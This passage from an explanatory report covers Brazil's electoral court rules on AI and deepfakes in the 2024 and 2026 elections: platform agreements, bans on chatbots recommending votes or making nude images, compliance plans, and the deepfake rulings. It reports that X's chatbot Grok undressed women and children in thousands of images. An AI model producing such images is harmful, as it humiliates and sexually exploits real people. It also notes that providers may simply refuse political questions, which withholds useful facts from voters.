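The court renewed the arrangement with the same seven companies in 2026, after a meeting that Correio Braziliense (2026) dates to 16 July. *Eleições 2026* (Gusmão, 2026) describes commitments on official information, reporting channels and action against false content. *TSE e big techs se unem para combater fake News* (Contado, 2026) also lists three AI companies as signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic and ElevenLabs, which makes voice-cloning software.

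The TSE's memoranda with platforms bind the companies only weakly. In its memorandum, Google agreed to train judges, publish a page on election search trends and offer protection against cyberattacks on election websites. It also agreed to review posts that the court flags, but under its own policies. The agreement involves no payment, either side can leave at any time by written notice, and it expires on 31 December 2026. X promised to cooperate within its "technical and commercial possibilities". The memoranda are useful for getting a reply from the right person at a company, but the enforceable duties come from the resolutions.

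Reports reach the companies through SIADE, the court's disinformation alert system. In 2024 voters could also report falsehoods by calling 1491, a free number. The Integrated Center to Combat Disinformation and Defend Democracy (CIEDDE), which Moraes opened at the TSE on 12 March 2024, is responsible for this work. It is meant to speed up communication between the electoral courts, federal prosecutors, the Ministry of Justice, the bar association and Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, so that removal orders and requests to block websites are not delayed in the last week of a campaign.

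The court has also warned voters about deepfakes in its campaigns, and its page Fato ou Boato ("Fact or Rumour") collects articles from independent fact-checking organisations. Under the 2024 resolution, judges may use these fact-checks to decide whether a candidate took enough care before publishing a claim.

### What AI systems may not do

Until 2026 the rules dealt with AI mainly as a tool for making campaign material, but voters had begun to ask chatbots about politics. Boselli and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Aláfia Lab in which 9.7% of Brazilians, and 13.3% of those aged 25 to 34, used chatbots as a source of information. A wrong answer in a private conversation is also harder for a rival or a journalist to notice than a false post.

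The 2026 resolution prohibits providers' AI systems from doing four things, even if a user asks:

- ranking, recommending or giving priority to candidates, parties or campaigns
- expressing a political opinion, recommending a vote or favouring anyone, directly or indirectly
- creating or altering sexual or nude images of candidates
- producing campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women

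The ban on sexual images is clear, and its purpose is to prevent humiliation that removing an image later does not undo. Early in 2026, X's chatbot, Grok, had undressed women and children in thousands of images.

A chatbot that tells a voter whom to choose plainly breaks the rule, but "indirectly" favouring a candidate is much harder to define. If a voter asks which candidates for governor support a new metro line, an accurate answer would name some and leave out others. An answer about criminal records might describe one candidate's conviction and a rival's clean record. The company's safest response is to refuse such questions or send the voter to the TSE's website, which avoids bias but withholds useful facts.

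### Compliance plans and foreign companies

The court mainly uses compliance plans, introduced by the 2026 resolution, to check that companies meet these duties. When Boselli and colleagues reviewed the resolution in March, they feared that only companies selling political ads would have to file plans, and that nobody outside the court would see them. The TSE's detailed order, published on 30 July, addressed much of this criticism. It covers social networks, public messaging channels and generative AI services with more than five million monthly users in Brazil, whether or not they sell political ads. The court can also demand simpler plans from smaller services that could significantly affect the election.

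Each company's plan must set out its measures, deadlines and expected results for each duty; a promise to obey the rules is not enough. For example, a platform must explain how it will put the 72-hour ban on new AI content into effect and what staff will do if the automatic system fails. AI providers must describe their safeguards against voting advice and sexual images, and against users' attempts to bypass those safeguards. Companies can keep technical details confidential, but must make public the existence, purpose and overall results of each measure.

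The plans were due on 16 August, the first day of online campaigning and 17 days after the court published the order. Mendes (2026) reports in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* that eleven platforms filed them, with measures including AI labels and ways to avoid recommending votes. The court then had seven weeks before the first round, and any company it asked for clarification had at least ten working days to reply. MidiaNews' *TSE aperta fiscalização de big techs; tempo e equipe são gargalos* (2026) identifies time and staff as the bottlenecks.

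Jornal de Brasília's *TSE afrouxa regras para big techs em nova versão de portaria* (2026) reports that the final order was softer on the companies than an earlier version and concentrated decisions in the hands of the court's president, Nunes Marques. The order does give the president authority over audits, confidentiality disputes and the approval of plans. The penalties for filing late are mild: a public notice, direct requests for information and no accreditation to sell political ads. Companies that file on time receive provisional accreditation before the court finishes reading their plans. Losing accreditation would hurt Meta but would matter little to a chatbot developer that sells no political ads. Anyone entitled to bring an electoral complaint can still take a company to court for breaking the order.

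Foreign companies may also withhold information by citing trade secrets or a prohibition in another country's law. If the court's president rejects the justification, the court records partial non-compliance and states publicly what information the company refused to provide.

Brazil can go further and block a service entirely. After X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, Moraes, acting as a Supreme Court justice, ordered internet providers to block the platform. The block lasted from 30 August to 8 October, through the first round of the municipal elections. The threat of a block is credible against a service that wants Brazilian users. But it can't stop someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can copy, from making fake images on a home computer. The authorities may also not notice a small foreign voice-cloning website until its clips are circulating.

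So far, outsiders can judge the chatbots mainly by what companies publish. A survey described in Conectas' *Digital platforms still fail to protect the integrity of elections, study says* found specific election policies for ChatGPT and Claude, though with gaps on risk assessment, audits and the effectiveness of safeguards. Google had scattered its information on Gemini across several pages, and the researchers found no specific policy for Llama or Grok. The survey covered written policies and did not test whether the chatbots refused to recommend a candidate. The court's order requires companies to plan tests of their safeguards before and during the election, but keeps the specific results confidential. The companies' final reports on how they carried out the plans are due on 19 December 2026, almost eight weeks after the second round, and may leave those results out.

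## How the rules were enforced in 2024 and 2026

### The deepfakes of 2024

The municipal elections of October 2024 were the first under the new rules. DFRLab's *Brazil’s electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* is the fullest record of the deepfakes that circulated, and covers 1 May to the second round on 27 October. DFRLab found 78 confirmed or alleged deepfakes of local candidates in 67 cities, just over 1% of Brazil's municipalities. Sixty-five of the deepfakes were of candidates for mayor.

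No reliable tool can search several platforms for synthetic content, so DFRLab searched for discussion of it, tracking the Portuguese words for "deepfake" and "artificial intelligence" on websites, X, Facebook and Instagram. It also followed 290 public WhatsApp groups about politics and 815 official profiles of mayoral candidates in the state capitals. This method misses fakes that were so convincing nobody questioned them or that stayed in private chats. It also picks up genuine recordings that a politician called fake.

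The true number was probably higher. Azevedo, in a University of Brasília dissertation, examined 101 appeal rulings by the regional electoral courts on alleged deepfakes from the same elections. DFRLab found 78 cases, and only 49 of those had reached the authorities. Several rulings may concern the same video, and in others the judges may have decided that the material was not a deepfake, but DFRLab probably still missed many disputes.

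It sorted 62 of its cases into six groups.

| Kind of deepfake | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accusation of a crime or misconduct | 27 | A candidate in Ribeirão Pires seems to admit tampering with an opinion poll |
| Imitation of journalists or news programmes | 10 | The television anchor William Bonner promises good news from a candidate in Itapecuru Mirim |
| Confusion about ballots, dates or events | 8 | A candidate in Monsenhor Gil seems to give voters misleading instructions for the ballot |
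| Humour and satire | 8 | Bruno Reis, a candidate in Salvador, dances to his own campaign song |
| Sexual images of women candidates | 5 | Faked nudes of candidates in four cities |
| Use of Lula or Bolsonaro | 4 | Bolsonaro seems to endorse Pablo Marçal in São Paulo, where he was backing someone else |

Of the other 16, one was a scam and 15 involved material that DFRLab could not obtain. WhatsApp was the main channel for 25 of the 78, ahead of Instagram with 13 and TikTok with three.

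Cases were easiest to judge when a campaign published a fake under its own name. In Paraíba, a candidate posted a clip in which the presenter of Jornal Nacional, Brazil's main television news programme, seemed to praise her. According to the complaint, she published the full video with her campaign's tax number on it. The local judge ruled that she had broken the deepfake ban, and TRE-PB, the state's regional court, heard the appeal. In 2025 the TSE justice André Mendonça upheld a fine in São Paulo state over a fake endorsement by Donald Trump.

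In both cases, the fake made the side that used it look good. False accusations were more common in DFRLab's sample and could do more harm, but people usually presented them as leaks, and a judge has nobody to fine when a leak is posted anonymously in a WhatsApp group. The ban seems to have worked better against candidates who used fakes of celebrities to promote themselves than against people who smeared a rival.

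### Sexual deepfakes of women candidates

The five sexual cases involved women running in Rio de Janeiro, São Paulo, Bauru and Taubaté. One was Tabata Amaral, a member of Congress running for mayor of São Paulo. On 7 September 2024 an account on X posted two fake pictures of her, one with Playboy bunny ears and the other in a swimsuit. The post had 2,200 likes and 138 shares when DFRLab checked it. The account was able to post the pictures even though Moraes had taken the most drastic measure available, blocking X, a week earlier.

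The deepfake ban gave these women little help because it covers only audio and video, and most of the fakes were still images. They could ask an electoral judge to remove the pictures as fabricated content or for lacking an AI label, and they could go to the police. Since 2018, editing a person into a nude or sexual scene has been a crime under the Penal Code, punishable by six months to a year of detention. The Electoral Code has since 2021 set a sentence of one to four years for humiliating a woman candidate because of her sex in order to hinder her campaign. Azevedo's conclusion that deepfakes of women candidates are a form of gendered political violence supports using the heavier Electoral Code offence.

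But a prosecution requires an identified culprit, and DFRLab reports no punishment in any of the five cases. In 2026 the TSE added duties that stop AI tools from making such images and require platforms to remove political violence against women. These duties are more promising because they work even when nobody can identify who made the image.

### When is a fake a deepfake?

The courts spent much of the next two years arguing about what counted as a deepfake. In Gravataí, in southern Brazil, the council candidate Paulo Silveira posted an Instagram picture of the mayoral candidate Luiz Zaffalon and his running mate as clowns, with a complaint about the local health service. The two men called it a deepfake and asked the court to cancel Silveira's registration. One judge ordered him to take the picture down at once. A second judge, Régis Pedrosa Barros, then found it in very poor taste but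 only "a crude montage".

DFRLab blames such confusion partly on unclear regulations, but the article the first judge applied clearly leaves out still images. The judge had removed a candidate's criticism of a public service in the middle of a campaign under a rule that did not cover it.

In the Fortaleza case, Evandro Leitão's video of fake celebrity endorsements clearly fitted the wording of the ban, but few voters can have believed that Barack Obama or Taylor Swift had endorsed him for mayor. The regional court in Ceará cancelled the R$15,000 fine because it did not think the video could help or harm any candidacy. Justice Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva of the TSE restored the fine, and Leitão appealed to the full court. He argued that the clip was obviously a joke, that the editing was crude and that regional courts had generally required a deepfake to look plausible.

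All seven justices rejected the appeal in a virtual session that ended on 8 May 2026. The TSE held that the ban is "objective", so faking content for electoral purposes violates it "regardless of proof of potential to mislead the voter". This made the rule easy to apply, since judges did not have to guess what voters would believe, but it left almost no room for harmless jokes.

The justices began to reconsider within months. Nunes Marques called them to a closed meeting on deepfakes in August. On August 25, Mendonça ordered the removal of a video of Flávio Bolsonaro and used the decision to propose a narrower definition of "deepfake". Gazeta de Novo's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026) reports that he wanted the term to cover only content realistic enough to be objectively capable of creating a false impression of authenticity.

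### The convention video

A week later the court had to decide on the most prominent deepfake of the campaign. Jair Bolsonaro, who is serving a 27-year sentence for leading an attempted coup, could not attend the PL convention in July. The party played a video in which an AI version of him called himself "imprisoned and silenced by an arbitrary decision" and asked supporters to welcome his son Flávio with open arms. The federation led by Lula's Workers' Party (PT) asked the TSE to remove the video and to punish both the deepfake and the early campaigning.

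On 1 September the court voted four to three not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro over the video. According to Abrão's *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (2026), Nunes Marques considered the convention a closed event, although the party had broadcast it on YouTube. He distinguished political support aimed at party members from propaganda aimed at voters. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) adds that he relied on the lack of an explicit request for votes. The dissenters replied that the court should weigh the AI manipulation whether or not anyone had asked for a vote.

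In the same ruling, the court set its two general conditions for the ban, realism and use as electoral propaganda. Reports differ on the votes. AP (2026) gives a 5–2 vote on the definition, while Meio News' *TSE decide que só IA com elevado nível de realidade é irregular* (2026) gives 5–2 as the vote on the limit to propaganda and names Villas Bôas Cueva and Floriano de Azevedo Marques as the two dissenters. TVT News agrees with Meio News, whose account is more detailed and probably correct. If it is correct, Estela Aranha, the third justice who voted against Flávio, accepted the limit but considered this video propaganda.

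Sources differ on why the court let the video go. Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, writes that the video did not qualify as a deepfake. AP reports that it was a deepfake, but not in a political advertisement for the public. AP's account fits the court's reasoning better. The party had made the video to reproduce Bolsonaro's face and voice, so it is hard to see how it could have failed a test of realism.

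Nunes Marques's view of the broadcast is the weakest part of the decision. A party that streams its convention on YouTube weeks before an election is talking to voters as well as members. The court can still rule differently in other cases, because it held that a broadcast does not "automatically" become propaganda and that judges should look at the content, language, audience and context. If the campaign had cut the same clip into an advertisement in September, the ban would have applied. But every party now knows that it can launch a candidate with a synthetic endorsement if it does so at a convention and doesn't ask for votes.

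### Can the two rulings stand together?

The May and September rulings are compatible on a narrow reading that separates a clip's realism from its potential to mislead voters. A flawless fake video of Obama backing a mayor in Ceará looks like a real recording even if nobody believes what it shows. A judge could therefore apply the September definition and still follow the May ruling, which requires judges not to ask whether anyone was fooled. The wording the court adopted, as AP quotes it, also omits Mendonça's phrase about a false impression of authenticity, which would have been much closer to the test the court rejected in May.

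The court's reasoning is still hard to reconcile with the September definition. The court treated Leitão's argument that his editing was crude as irrelevant. Under the September definition, it would have had to watch the video and decide whether the celebrities looked real. He might still have lost, but for a different reason than the one the court gave.

New members alone do not explain the change. Cármen Lúcia had left and Dias Toffoli had joined, but three of the four justices in the September majority, Nunes Marques, Mendonça and Antonio Carlos Ferreira, had also voted to fine Leitão. Villas Bôas Cueva, who wrote the May ruling, opened the dissent in September. Campaigns had had almost four months to plan around the earlier rule when the court relaxed it two weeks into the official campaign. The court could have avoided much of the confusion by saying openly that it was changing course.

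### Satire

Leitão's lawyers relied on a 2018 Supreme Court ruling that protects humour and exaggeration as well as truthful speech. The ruling struck down parts of the Elections Law that barred broadcasters from using audio and video tricks to ridicule candidates. Moraes, who later presided over the TSE when it adopted the deepfake ban, wrote the lead opinion. The precedent is awkward for the TSE because a deepfake is a more advanced version of the same tricks.

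The Supreme Court was protecting people who mock the powerful, but Leitão was a candidate using other people's fame to advertise himself, so the Court's reasoning fit his case poorly. If a joke excused the use of a cloned celebrity, any campaign caught using one could claim to have been joking. The free-speech argument is much stronger when a comedian or an ordinary voter makes the video, a situation the May ruling did not address.

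The new definition protects some satire, depending on how realistic the editing looks rather than on its purpose or the harm it does. In 2024 Brian Masçon, a council candidate in Baependi, put his own face on a girl from a popular Brazilian meme. Someone used the same meme against Thiago Silva, a candidate for mayor of Rondonópolis, who reported it to the electoral authorities. Nobody would mistake either clip for a real recording, so neither would now count as a deepfake. Bruno Reis's dancing videos are more likely to count, because a candidate might really dance to his own jingle, though it is hard to say whom they harmed. A comedian's impression is also more likely to count if it is convincing.

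Even crude satire needs an AI label if a court treats it as campaign material. Lindbergh Farias, a PT deputy, posted the AI football video on Instagram on 13 June 2026, and the PL challenged it before the campaign as early negative campaigning against Flávio Bolsonaro. On 14 August the TSE unanimously endorsed Mendonça's order against the video, treating the missing AI notice as a matter of transparency and not as part of the deputy's freedom to criticise. This approach handles political humour more sensibly than the ban does, since Farias could have made the same joke with a notice on it. Less than three weeks after winning this case, the PL successfully defended an AI video of its own.

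### The 2026 campaign

The September ruling on one video could influence more than 50 other suits, including cases over simulated endorsements and opinion polls that never took place, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026).

Meio News' *TSE bate recorde e contabiliza mais de 800 ações* (2026) reported a much larger figure before the runoff between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro on 25 October. The TSE had registered 804 suits by 21 October, compared with 325 in 2022 and 388 in 2018. The count covers suits about technology in the presidential race, not deepfakes specifically, and includes arguments over whether a WhatsApp channel belongs to a campaign. It leaves out the races for governor and Congress, where complaints start in the regional courts. The presidential campaigns fought over online content in court about two and a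 half times as often as in 2022, but the total cannot show whether deepfakes became more common. Some of the increase may reflect lawyers having learned to use the rules.

Most suits of this kind end in a removal order or a fine. The court advertises loss of office more than any other penalty, and in July 2026 the TSE's international bulletin reported a justice's promise that politicians who abused AI would lose their mandates. The known outcomes have been much milder. DFRLab reported no loss of registration among its 78 cases. In Gravataí, the judge rejected the claim on which a request for loss of registration depended. Leitão, who won the 2024 election, received only a fine.

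Losing a mandate requires a separate, slower procedure, a judicial investigation of abuse of power. By late October, the TSE had admitted 12 of these from the presidential race, concerning possible abuse of political or economic power or of public authority. Meio News does not link any of them to a deepfake. Lawyers close to the campaigns expect judgment nearer to the 2030 elections, when the winner's four-year term would be almost over. A candidate considering a deepfake will therefore think mainly of a fine of at most R$30,000, although losing the mandate remains possible.

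### Speed and proof

The courts are slow even when they only have to order a removal. An interviewee told Correio Braziliense (2026) in July that a forged video released just before a vote can reach millions of people in minutes, while judges and official denials necessarily take longer, and that the damage is often irreversible. Removal orders are also less effective on WhatsApp, where DFRLab found the most cases, because they can take down a public post but not the copies people have saved and forwarded privately.

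Judges also have to know whether a recording is fake, and experts cannot always tell. During the runoff in Fortaleza, an audio clip circulated on WhatsApp in which a voice like that of André Fernandes, Leitão's opponent, discussed paying pastors and community leaders for votes. Fernandes called it a deepfake and accused Leitão of making it. Specialists and detection software consulted by Projeto Comprova, a Brazilian fact-checking group, produced inconclusive results. When DFRLab published its findings a month after the vote, Fernandes had offered no evidence that the audio was false. Fernandes also took Leitão to court over the celebrity video, which was clearly fake without any investigation.

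A similar dispute arose in Palmas, the capital of Tocantins. Mayoral candidate Professor Júnior Geo broadcast a recording on television in which a voice attributed to his rival Janad Valcari called an employee an idiot. Valcari said it was an audio deepfake, and the case was still under investigation in late November, after the election.

Once voters know that anyone can clone a voice, a candidate can dismiss a real recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend." The deepfake ban may increase the temptation, because it also lets the candidate file a legal complaint. A genuine victim of a deepfake will find it hard to prove that they never said something. Six candidates in DFRLab's study did not leave this to the courts and paid for advertisements on Meta's platforms to tell voters that they had been deepfaked. An advertisement can run the same day, but it also alerts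 people who had never seen the fake.
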